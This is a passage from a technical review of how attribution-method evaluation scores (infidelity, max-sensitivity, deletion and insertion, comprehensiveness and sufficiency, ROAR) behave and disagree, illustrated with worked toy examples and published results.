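Yeh and colleagues then show that several existing methods minimise infidelity for some choice of perturbation:

| Perturbation | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A vanishingly small change to one feature | Gradient |
| One feature set to zero | Occlusion |
| Random sets of features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Shapley values |
| The whole input replaced by a fixed baseline | Any attribution that satisfies completeness |

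The last three rows describe attributions in their global form. Under the Shapley weights, the probability of removing a particular set of k out of d features is proportional to (d − 1) / [C(d, k)·k·(d − k)], where C(d, k) is the number of sets of that size. With four points, each single point and each triple gets a weight of 0.25, and each pair gets 0.125. The weight is infinite when k = 4, which in practice forces the attributions to sum to the total change.

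The fixed baseline is a very weak test. With I = x, the formula averages over only one perturbation, so any local attribution that predicts a total change of 1 in the four-point example has zero infidelity. This includes both the even split and (1, 0, 0, 0), which gives all the credit to the first point.

A richer mixture of perturbations can have the opposite problem, where no attribution scores zero. If the evaluator removes point 2, point 3 or both, with equal probability, the true changes in the model's output are 0, 0 and 0.8. The best symmetric prediction is 0.267 for each point and 0.533 for the pair, which gives an infidelity of 0.071. No list of four numbers can remove this error, because it comes from the redundancy in the model.

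### How the perturbation favors a method

These results mean that the choice of perturbation partly determines which attribution method scores best. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) argues more generally that, for any score that measures error over artificial inputs around a data point, one can define a new method as the attribution that minimises that error, and this method will score best by definition.

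*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a theorem about simple models, such as linear ones, that approximate a complicated model around a given input. However well such an approximation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least d, the smallest worst-case error that any simple model of that type could achieve over all inputs. The theorem is only interesting when d is large, meaning that no simple model of that type stays close to the complicated model over all inputs.

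Infidelity is still meaningful when the perturbations match the question. If a hospital wants to know what would happen when a sensor drops out for ten minutes, removing ten-minute segments is the right test, and an attribution that predicts the results is useful. But the score applies only to that kind of removal. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) likewise describes its infidelity scores as faithfulness under a particular protocol for images.

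A common choice in practice is to add a little random noise to every feature, which strongly favors gradients. Suppose I is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each feature, and σ is small enough that the model is nearly linear over that range. Then Δ ≈ I·∇f(x), where ∇f is the gradient, and the formula reduces to

INFD ≈ σ²·‖Φ − ∇f(x)‖².

When the noise is small, infidelity is essentially the squared distance between the attribution and the gradient, multiplied by a constant. Yeh and colleagues intended infidelity for "significant perturbations", but Captum's example code uses σ = 0.003, and *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, uses 50 draws with σ = 0.02. Evaluators who copy these settings mostly measure whether a method reproduces the gradient, so they won't penalise saliency for missing a feature whose effect has levelled off.

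### Why rescaling matters

Multiplying an attribution by 2 leaves its ranking unchanged, and therefore its deletion and insertion scores. It does change the infidelity. Expanding the square for an attribution cΦ gives

INFD(cΦ) = c²·E[(I·Φ)²] − 2c·E[(I·Φ)·Δ] + E[Δ²].

This is a parabola in c, so infidelity grows quickly when the attribution values are too large. In the four-point example with blocks, the even split scores 0. Doubling it to (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) gives errors of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and an infidelity of 0.22. That is the same as the score for an attribution of all zeros, and slightly worse than the 0.213 for occlusion, which misses the middle block.

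Many methods have no natural scale, because their designers only meant them to produce heatmaps. Captum therefore has an option that multiplies the attribution by the value of c at the bottom of the parabola,

β = E[(I·Φ)·Δ] / E[(I·Φ)²].

The doubled attribution has β = 0.5, so its score returns to 0. However, Captum's source code does not require β to be positive. The attribution (−0.1, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1) has the wrong sign everywhere and an ordinary infidelity of 0.88, but its β is −1, so its normalised score is a perfect 0. Anyone who uses the option should also report the sign of β.

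Substituting β into the parabola gives a normalised infidelity of E[Δ²]·(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between predicted and actual changes, computed without subtracting their averages. This is close to the correlation Ancona and colleagues started with, except that squaring r discards its sign. The factor E[Δ²] remains, so a model whose output changes more tends to have higher infidelity even when r is the same. Rescaling the attributions therefore does not make scores comparable across models or datasets.

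Yeh and colleagues applied optimal scaling to all their published figures, but Captum leaves this option off by default. They also used 1,000 perturbations per input, while Captum's default is 10. A default Captum score therefore can't be compared with theirs, even on the same model.

### Max-sensitivity

For an input x and a radius r, Yeh and colleagues define

SENS-MAX(Φ, f, x, r) = max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

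Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution when the input moves anywhere within distance r. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) contrasts this worst case with other robustness measures, which average the differences between explanations of similar inputs.

A close relative is the local Lipschitz constant, which divides each change in the attribution by the distance the input moved:

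SENS-LIPS = sup ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖δ‖ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

Max-sensitivity is at most r times this constant. The two measures differ greatly when an attribution jumps, as gradients often do in ReLU networks. In the four-point example, points 2 and 3 are tied. If the software breaks the tie towards point 2, the gradient is (0.1, 0.4, 0, 0.1). Raising point 3 from 2 to 2.001 makes it the larger value and changes the gradient to (0.1, 0, 0.4, 0.1). The distance between the two gradients is √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.566. The Lipschitz ratio is 566 for this step and grows without limit as the step shrinks, while max-sensitivity is 0.566 for any small radius.

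Yeh and colleagues say the main attraction of max-sensitivity is that it is easy to estimate by random sampling, though one NeurIPS reviewer didn't see why sampling wouldn't work for the alternatives. Sampling also biases the estimate downward, because the largest change in a sample can never exceed the true maximum. Suppose point 2 is 2.018, point 3 is 2 and the radius is 0.01 for each point. The switch is still possible, but only 0.5% of random moves trigger it. Ten samples, Captum's default, would give a max-sensitivity of 0 about 95% of the time, and the 50 samples that Yeh and colleagues used would give 0 about 78% of the time.

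Max-sensitivity also depends on the units of the attributions. Yeh and colleagues rescale attributions to length 1 before comparing them, and Captum divides the change by the size of the original attribution. In the example, either method changes the score from 0.566 to 1.33. Captum's default radius is 0.02, while the original experiments used 0.1.

### What a low max-sensitivity is worth

An attribution that returns the same numbers for every input, such as a heatmap that always highlights the centre of the picture, has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible score, whatever the model does. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this, and a NeurIPS reviewer observed that the score does not use the model's outputs. Max-sensitivity therefore provides no evidence of faithfulness and is useful only alongside a score that does.

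An unstable attribution can also be accurate. In the four-point example, the gradient jumps because the model has switched from using point 2 to using point 3. Someone who wants to know which value the model is currently using should want the attribution to jump, but the jump would mislead someone who wants to know which measurements matter for this kind of series, since raising one reading by 0.001 shouldn't change that answer.

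Yeh and colleagues link the two scores by proving that if a small change in the input changes an attribution much more than the model's output, the attribution's infidelity must be high at some nearby input. With single-point removal and a radius of 0.01, their bound implies that the gradient's infidelity is at least 0.038 at some input within that radius. At the original input, it is 0.16. With the blocks {1}, {2, 3} and {4}, the bound is uninformative because the gradient predicts 0.8 for the middle block both before and after the jump. Whether the instability counts as unfaithful therefore also depends on the perturbation.

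The word "sensitivity" has several other meanings in this literature, and confusing them can reverse the interpretation of a result. Sundararajan and colleagues' Sensitivity(a) axiom requires that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. Satisfying this axiom or sensitivity-n is good, whereas a high max-sensitivity is usually bad. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) avoids some of the confusion by treating sensitivity in the max-sensitivity sense as a synonym for "attributional robustness".

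### The two smoothing theorems

A constant attribution is stable but useless, so an attribution needs to be faithful as well as stable. Yeh and colleagues prove that averaging can improve both at once. Their smoothed attribution Φk is a weighted average of the attributions at inputs z around x, with weights k(x, z). If Φ is the gradient and the weights follow a Gaussian curve, this is SmoothGrad.

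The stability theorem bounds the max-sensitivity of Φk at x by the weighted average of the max-sensitivities of Φ at the surrounding inputs. The proof moves the whole neighbourhood along with x and applies the triangle inequality, which requires non-negative weights that depend only on the offset z − x. The theorem does not guarantee that smoothing lowers the max-sensitivity at every input. If point 2 is 2.5 and point 3 is 2, the gradient can't switch within a radius of 0.01, so its max-sensitivity is 0. Averaging over a wide enough neighbourhood includes inputs where point 3 is larger, so the smoothed gradient varies slightly with x and its max-sensitivity is above 0.

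The theorem about faithfulness is

INFD(Φk, f, x) ≤ C2 / (1 − 2√C1) · (weighted average of INFD(Φ, f, z) over nearby z).

C1 is small when, on average, the model's response to the perturbation differs little between x and its neighbours compared with the error the neighbours' attributions make in predicting the response at x. C2 is the square of the average error divided by the average squared error. It can't exceed 1, and it is small when the errors of neighbouring attributions have opposite signs and cancel out.

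The four-point example illustrates the theorem. In a tiny neighbourhood of the tie, half the gradients are (0.1, 0.4, 0, 0.1) and half are (0.1, 0, 0.4, 0.1), so their average is the even split, (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1). When point 2 is removed, half the gradients predict a change of 0.8 and half predict 0, while the true change is essentially 0. The average error is 0.4, which squares to 0.16, and the average squared error is 0.32. The same holds for point 3, so C2 is 0.5, and C1 is close to 0. The bound is 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08, which equals the infidelity of the even split. A wider neighbourhood also makes the attribution stable. With uniform noise of up to 0.2 on each point, the max-sensitivity for a radius of 0.01 falls from 0.566 to about 0.03.

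The printed condition for this theorem appears to be wrong. Both the statement and the proof require C1 ≤ 1/√2, or about 0.71. But the proof divides by 1 − 2√C1, which is positive only when C1 is below 1/4. At 1/4 the bound is undefined, and above that it is negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. Applying the triangle inequality to the root-mean-square errors fixes this by replacing 1 − 2√C1 with (1 − √C1)², which is positive for every C1 below 1 and gives a slightly tighter bound.

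Even with the right condition, the theorem guarantees an improvement only when C2 is small enough. If C1 is 0.04, for example, the original bound requires C2 to be below 0.6. The bound also uses the average infidelity around x, which Yeh and colleagues assume is close to the infidelity at x. A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether anyone could estimate the constants in practice, and the experiments don't report them. So the theorem shows how smoothing can help, but not whether it will help on a particular network. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) also treats the result as conditional and cites other work in which averaging explanations over a region drastically reduced faithfulness.

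Yeh and colleagues found both effects on MNIST. As they widened the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. A reviewer judged from the plot that the best radius was around 1, well above the 0.2 used in the main experiments, so those experiments may understate the benefit of smoothing.

Retraining the model can also improve both scores. If the curvature of f near x is at most L, the gradient's max-sensitivity is at most L·r, and its infidelity is at most (L²/2)·E‖I‖⁴. Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to fool it, tends to reduce curvature. The gradient's infidelity was 0.36 on an adversarially trained MNIST network, compared with 2.42 on an ordinary one. Part of that drop may simply be due to smaller changes in the model's output, because infidelity includes the factor E[Δ²].

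### Results on three image datasets

Yeh and colleagues scored global attributions on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet, averaging over 50 images. They measured infidelity by removing squares from the images. "Square" is the attribution that minimises infidelity under this perturbation, estimated from 20,000 random squares, and "SG" means smoothed with SmoothGrad.

| Method | MNIST max-sens. | MNIST infid. | CIFAR-10 max-sens. | CIFAR-10 infid. | ImageNet max-sens. | ImageNet infid. |
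|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 | 2.38 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Gradient-SG | 0.28 | 1.89 | 1.15 | 13.94 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 16.03 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients-SG | 0.26 | 1.72 | 0.90 | 15.90 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 2.38 | 1.18 | 15.99 | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| Guided Backpropagation-SG | 0.29 | 1.88 | 1.15 | 13.93 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
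| Square | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 2.27 | 1.33 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.35 | 1.20 | 0.93 | 5.78 | – | – |

Square is designed to minimise infidelity, so it was bound to have the lowest score on every dataset, apart from sampling error. Its scores show only how far the other methods are from the best achievable result. KernelSHAP's second place on MNIST and CIFAR-10 is consistent with this, since it also fits a regression to the effects of removing groups of pixels. When Yeh and colleagues switched to the Shapley perturbation, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

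Smoothing never worsened infidelity or max-sensitivity in the table, but the gains varied. On ImageNet, it roughly halved max-sensitivity but lowered infidelity by at most 0.01. For the plain gradient on CIFAR-10, it lowered infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94 and left max-sensitivity at 1.15. The gains were clearest for local attributions on MNIST, scored with a noisy baseline, where smoothing cut the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

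The ImageNet columns also show that max-sensitivity has little to do with faithfulness to a given perturbation. Of the seven methods there, Square has the lowest infidelity but the highest max-sensitivity, at 1.33. That is large in absolute terms, since two orthogonal attributions of length 1 are only 1.41 apart.

Yeh and colleagues also randomised the last layer of a ResNet-50 and compared the heatmaps before and after. When signs were ignored, the gradient-based maps had rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.62 with the originals, while Square's maps had 0.28. This is better evidence for Square than its infidelity, because Square was not designed to pass this check. With signs included, all the correlations were between 0.10 and 0.18, and Square no longer stood out.

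### The study with 16 people

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether attributions with low infidelity help people understand a model. They made images with a photograph of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model that relied only on the photograph and another that relied only on the caption. Each of 16 participants saw the input, the prediction and a heatmap, and had to work out which half the model was using. "Optimal" is the attribution that minimises infidelity when the perturbation removes the left or the right half.

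| | Gradient | Gradient-SG | Integrated Gradients | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Participants' accuracy | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.88 |

Accuracy rises as infidelity falls, and Yeh and colleagues conclude that the score agrees with human judgement in this setting. The evidence is limited because each participant did only eight tasks, one for each combination of model and attribution, so each accuracy comes from 32 answers. The accuracies correspond to 15, 16, 17 and 28 correct answers. Guessing would give about 16, so there is no detectable sign that participants learned anything from the three standard methods, and a difference of one answer can't establish an order among them.

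The result for the optimal attribution is too large to be chance, but the experimenters gave the method a big advantage by setting it to compare the two halves of the image, the same comparison the participants had to make. In most applications, nobody knows beforehand which regions to compare. The study shows that people can use an attribution whose perturbation matches their question, but it doesn't show that low infidelity under some other perturbation would help them.

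A larger experiment found no such agreement for a different automatic score. Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, showed 62 people photographs of happy or angry faces with only the highest-ranked 5% to 60% of pixels visible. People recognised the expression most accurately with Guided Backpropagation, then layer-wise relevance propagation, then the plain gradient. The model's accuracy on the same masked images did not rank the methods consistently. However, the participants were identifying expressions rather than working out what the model relied on, so the mismatch may mean only that people and the model use different pixels.

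## What formal analysis says about disagreement between the scores

A heatmap can be interpreted in several ways. If point 2 of a series has the highest attribution, a reader could conclude that the output depends on point 2, that point 2 is enough to produce most of the output, or that removing it would lower the output by a particular amount. One of these conclusions can be true while another is false. In the four-point example, where x = (1, 2, 2, 1) and f(x) = 0.1·x1 + 0.4·max(x2, x3) + 0.1·x4, point 2 alone produces 0.8 of the output, but removing it doesn't change the output.

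Deletion tests whether the output depends on the top-ranked features, and insertion tests whether those features are enough to produce it. Infidelity tests how accurately the attributions predict numerical changes in the output. Max-sensitivity only compares attributions with each other, so it doesn't test any claim about the output. The scores can therefore disagree even when an evaluator computes all of them perfectly. Researchers are divided over whether these differences are the main reason the scores disagree in practice, or whether some of the scores are bad measurements.

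### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text models, proposed separate scores for dependence and sufficiency. The explanation they score is a rationale R, a set of words that supposedly supports the prediction, and f is the probability of the predicted class:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

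Higher comprehensiveness is better because removing the words the model relied on should lower its confidence. Lower sufficiency is better because those words alone should preserve the prediction.

In the four-point example, with zeros for missing points, the rationale {2, 3} has a comprehensiveness of 0.8 and a sufficiency of 0.2. The rationale {1, 2} has 0.1 on both, so {2, 3} is better by comprehensiveness and {1, 2} by sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues argue that the quality of a rationale depends on its intended use, and they didn't try to choose between the two scores. Deletion and insertion curves are much the same two tests, repeated at every cutoff in a ranking.

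### Why deletion and insertion disagree

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, derive a formula that explains when the two curves favor different rankings. They split the change in output into the effect of each feature alone and the interactions, which are the extra effects of changing several features together. The sum of the n + 1 values on a curve is then

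Σ (n − last(u) + 1)·Δu, over all sets u of features.

Here Δu is the effect that belongs to the set u, and last(u) is the position of its lowest-ranked member. For the empty set, Δu is the starting output and last(u) is 0. An interaction contributes nothing until the last of its features changes, and then contributes to every remaining point on the curve.

Without interactions, deletion and insertion always agree if they use the same replacement value, because a ranking that raises the insertion area lowers the deletion area by the same amount. They can therefore disagree only when points interact. In the four-point example, points 2 and 3 are redundant, which gives an interaction of −0.8 for both insertion and deletion. The insertion area is higher when this negative term enters late, so one of the two points should be ranked last, but the deletion area is lower when it enters early, so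 both points should be ranked first.

Ranking features by Shapley value doesn't always give the best insertion score. Suppose three features add 3, 2 and 1 to the output on their own, and the first two have an interaction of −1.5. Their Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting them in that order gives an insertion sum of 11, but inserting the third feature before the second gives 11.5. Hama and colleagues don't count this as an error in either measure. The Shapley value averages a feature's effect over every possible set of other features, while the curve uses only one such set per feature. They also prove that the Shapley ranking is always best for models, such as logistic regression, that apply an increasing function to a sum of separate effects.

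### What each score can't detect

Because deletion and insertion depend only on the ranking, the attributions (4, 3, 2, 1), (100, 3, 2, 1) and (−1, −2, −3, −4) all get the same scores. An evaluator who relies on these scores won't notice if an attribution exaggerates its top feature or has the wrong signs.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use even less information, because they ignore the order of words within the rationale. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) gives the example of two attributions that rank "like" and "movie" as the top two words, but in opposite order, and get the same scores. The paper's alternative randomly masks part of each word's internal vector in proportion to the word's attribution, so that the size of each attribution affects the result.

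Infidelity does depend on size, but only in the directions that the evaluator perturbs. If Φ* is an attribution with the lowest possible infidelity, expanding the square gives

INFD(Φ) = INFD(Φ*) + E[(I·(Φ − Φ*))²].

An error that is orthogonal to every perturbation I therefore does not increase infidelity. In the earlier test with the blocks {1}, {2, 3} and {4}, every local attribution of the form (0.1, 0.2 + t, 0.2 − t, 0.1) predicts the right change for the middle block, because t cancels out. With t = 100, the attribution is the absurd (0.1, 100.2, −99.8, 0.1), but its infidelity is still a perfect 0. The deletion score does differ between these attributions. With t = 0 the ranking is 2, 3, 1, 4, which has the best possible score, and with t = 0.2 it is 2, 1, 4, 3, which has the worst.

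Adding the same heatmap to every attribution doesn't change max-sensitivity, because the heatmap cancels when the evaluator subtracts one attribution from another. Captum's version divides the change by the size of the attribution, so adding an irrelevant heatmap can improve the score. In the four-point example, adding 100 to the gradient's first value at every input lowers its score from 1.33 to below 0.01.

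### Rank non-equivalence

Shanklin and colleagues call two scores rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the scores rank two explanations in opposite orders. They use a model with four features, each either present or absent, to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent to one another.

The model outputs 20 when all four features are present. Removing only feature 1 lowers the output by 12, only feature 2 by 3, only feature 3 by 2, and only feature 4 by 1. With only two features present, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. With one feature or none, it is 0. The infidelity column below is based on removing one feature at a time, and the next two columns use the top two features as the rationale. The last two columns give the deletion and insertion scores for the same model, computed with the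 trapezoid rule.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower) | Comprehensiveness (higher) | Deletion (lower) | Insertion (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 | 6 | 7.5 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 | 7.25 | 8.25 |

Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each give the best score to a different attribution, and deletion and insertion rank the three attributions in opposite orders. Deletion and comprehensiveness also differ on which attribution is best, although both test dependence. (12, 3, 2, 1) does best on deletion because removing feature 1 first immediately lowers the output by 12. Comprehensiveness uses only the output after both top features are removed, which is lowest for (2, 1, 4, 3).

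The proof needs only one example, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen with real models. The definition of rank-non-equivalence is also easy to satisfy. Infidelity with single points removed and infidelity with blocks removed meet it, since they ranked occlusion and the even split in opposite orders in the four-point example.

### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Covert and colleagues described attribution methods by three choices: how they remove features, which model behavior they analyse and how they summarise each feature's influence. Shanklin and colleagues later described scores in a similar way, as a set of comparisons between the original input and altered inputs, an assessment of the model's response to each comparison, and an aggregation of the assessments into one number. For infidelity, the comparisons are random perturbations, the assessment is the squared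 prediction error with its sign reversed, and the aggregation is an average.

They rewrite eight scores in this form and sort them into three groups:

| Group | Scores | What counts in an attribution's favor |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation | Its values predict or track changes in the output |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, prediction gap on important features | Altering the features it picks out changes the output |
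| Retained support | Sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features | The features it picks out keep the output high, or altering the others changes little |

Faithfulness correlation compares summed attributions with output changes over random sets of features, much like the sensitivity-n test. The two prediction gaps add noise to features instead of removing them, and measure the average absolute change in the output. Deletion and AOPC are both in the dependence group. Max-sensitivity doesn't fit the description, which requires every assessment to use the model's outputs.

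### Faithfulness as an incomplete requirement

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for the disagreement: researchers might have rival ideas of faithfulness, share one idea but fill in its details differently, or measure the same quantity with different errors. They favor the second. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation must be accurate about the model's behavior, but an attribution doesn't specify which behavior it describes, which altered inputs matter or how strictly the description must hold. Someone has to supply these details, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that the intended use must justify the choice.

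Part of this argument is close to circular. The description covers only scores that compare outputs on original and altered inputs, so it isn't surprising that all eight share a standard of accuracy. The simpler point seems right, and doesn't depend on the description: nobody can check a claim until it is definite.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, had already called faithfulness a "vague and incomplete" requirement. They studied text models in which one component selects words and another predicts from those words alone. By the usual standard, the selected words are a faithful explanation, because the predictor saw nothing else. But the selecting component could make the decision itself and signal it through the pattern of selected words. When Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier on these patterns without the words, it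 matched one model's decisions on film reviews 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They note that nothing prevents the predictor from using the pattern, though this result doesn't prove that it did.

They list eight claims that a reader might take highlighted text to make, including that the text supports the decision, that it is sufficient for the decision and that it contains everything that informed it. They propose working out which claim users will read into an explanation, then designing the system to make that claim true. Shanklin and colleagues add that an evaluator should justify choosing that claim.

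Their test case is consumer credit, where American lenders who reject an applicant must state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley contributions to the difference between the applicant and an approved reference profile. A reference close to the approval threshold suits the purpose of a rejection notice, because applicants need to know where they fell short.

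The purpose is less helpful when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the model's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The Shapley value gives credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting anything on the notice. An applicant whose credit use was recorded wrongly would have no reason to check it.

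Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has the opposite problem. When two factors are each enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither gets credit. This is the same redundancy as in points 2 and 3 of the four-point series. The intended use can therefore narrow the choice of score but not settle it.

### The case that some scores measure badly

Shanklin and colleagues reject measurement error as the main explanation partly because their description reproduces each score exactly. But reproducing a score doesn't show that it correctly identifies which parts of the intact photograph the model used, which is what people want to know. A deletion score is computed on photographs with parts blacked out, so it can be wrong about the intact one. Zhao and Aletras also raise this off-distribution problem for text. In their experiments, ordinary comprehensiveness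 scored a real attribution higher than a random one only 39% of the time.

A physics example from Hama and colleagues shows how large the error can be. They trained a network to predict a mass from measurements of two electrons after a collision, using data with masses from 2 to 110 GeV. They then paired collisions at random and swapped the measurements one at a time. Many of the measurements can be calculated from the others, so a mixture of two collisions can be physically inconsistent. For one pair, the network responded so strongly to the mixtures that the insertion area exceeded 150 GeV, compared with an average of about 30 for KernelSHAP. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP both correctly identified the measurements behind this response, so they scored highly for explaining how the network behaves on artificial data.

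The choice of reference also affected whether the two scores agreed. Across 2,000 collisions, the correlation between KernelSHAP's insertion and deletion results was 0.82 when the reference was a similar collision with a very different prediction, 0.59 when it was the average collision and −0.28 when it was a random one. Some of this is probably because the network never predicts a negative mass, which limits how far deletion can lower the output. But the claims being tested were the same each time, so a difference in claims can't explain the change of sign.

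*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the replacement value also strongly affects which attribution methods score best on deletion and insertion. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attributions as faithful only if they predict the effects of interventions within a set tolerance and the model was trained on the kind of altered input that the interventions create. By that definition, blacking out pixels can't establish faithfulness for an ordinary image classifier that was never trained on blacked-out images.

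### Which disagreements each view explains

The disagreements in the four-point example and in Shanklin and colleagues' model come from interactions. Measurement error can't explain them, because both models are fully known and every output is exact. An engineer needs a test of dependence to find which sensor failures would change a model's output, and a test of sufficiency to find the smallest set of sensors that would preserve the output.

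Measurement error is the better explanation when the claim stays the same but the result changes with an incidental setting, such as the number of random perturbations, or the choice between grey and noise when both are only meant to represent a missing pixel.

Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement value can be either an incidental setting or part of the question. A rejected borrower, for example, has reason to want a comparison with someone who barely qualified. For a time series, replacing values with zero is a sensible test if the sensor reports zero when it fails, but arbitrary if zero only stands for "no information". Two replacements can also give different results that are both correct, because they answer different questions. In an image example from Hama and colleagues, inserting pixels into a blurred copy may show that a classification depends on many pixels,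 while swapping in pixels from an image designed to fool the network may show that changing a few is enough to overturn it.

A measurement flaw and a difference in what the attributions claim can both affect the same test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that the usual scores can penalise attributions unfairly, because the test removes more information for some than for others. Its scores correct for the expected loss, but the corrected curves still separate attributions that find a compact set of sufficient evidence from those that find broader evidence.

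With a real network, it is hard to tell how much of a disagreement comes from each source. If deletion and insertion use the same replacement value, any disagreement between them comes from interactions, according to Hama and colleagues' formula. But an interaction may come from real redundancy in the input or from the network's strange response to a half-erased input, and the formula does not separate these two causes.

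## Experiments on images that tested the scores themselves

A model's score may fall during deletion because evidence was removed or because the image was damaged. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the effect of damage can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every test image with the mean colour. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. So most of the information needed to classify the images had survived, but the original network couldn't use it.

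Scattered holes in an image seem to do particular harm. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added a random mask to a deletion test of several popular attribution methods, and attributed the falling score partly to the isolation of the remaining pixels and partly to lost information. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) projected a network's internal representations of 100 bird photographs during deletion and insertion onto a plane, alongside those of 500 intact photographs. With 40% of a photograph masked, its point already lay far from the intact ones. Blurring also moved the points away, but less far. Such projections distort distances, so Hooker and colleagues' accuracy figures are better evidence.

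### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed to fix the problem by letting a network get used to the damage. Their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), works as follows:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In every image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the mean colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
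3. For each copy, train a new network from random initial weights and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. Do this five times and average.
4. Compare the result with the accuracy after removing pixels at random, or in the order given by an edge detector. Lower accuracy means a better attribution method.

They first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label. They deliberately used the worst ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. A linear model's accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good. When the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

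The main experiment covered 18 attribution methods and three datasets: ImageNet, Food 101 and Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. It used 540 modified datasets with five networks trained on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random removal at every level, and SmoothGrad was no better. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, two variants of SmoothGrad, clearly beat random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps instead of their mean.

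Squaring a single map, without any averaging, made the three basic methods slightly better than random. Squaring changes the ranking of pixels only by removing their signs, which moves strongly negative pixels from the bottom to the top. The basic methods therefore did poorly partly because they ranked evidence against the class as the least important part of the image.

### The retrained network is a different network

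Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR doesn't test the network that produced the attributions. They argue that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network too. That seems reasonable, but if accuracy doesn't drop, this doesn't show that the pixels were unimportant to the original network. Suppose a hospital's chest-scan model depends on a marker in the corner of the film, and a heatmap correctly highlights the marker. Without the marker, a new network can learn to use the lung instead and stay just as accurate, so ROAR would give the correct heatmap a poor score.

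Hooker and colleagues expected redundancy to cause a sharp drop in accuracy once every copy of the information was removed, which is one reason they measured several levels of removal. In the hospital example, though, a correct attribution would not need to rank the lung highly, so the drop would come late. ROAR measures how much information about the label the highlighted pixels contain. This matches what the original network relies on only if that network uses most of the available evidence.

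ROAR also scores attribution methods, not individual heatmaps, because each accuracy depends on the whole dataset. A doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the heatmap for one patient.

### Information in the shape of the mask

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates another problem with retraining, using a simple task. A network classifies whether an object is in the left or right half of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, so ROAR paints over it. The retrained network can then tell which half the object was in from the position of the painted patch. Its accuracy stays high, so the good attribution gets a bad score.

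They analyse the leak using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. If C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the damaged image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

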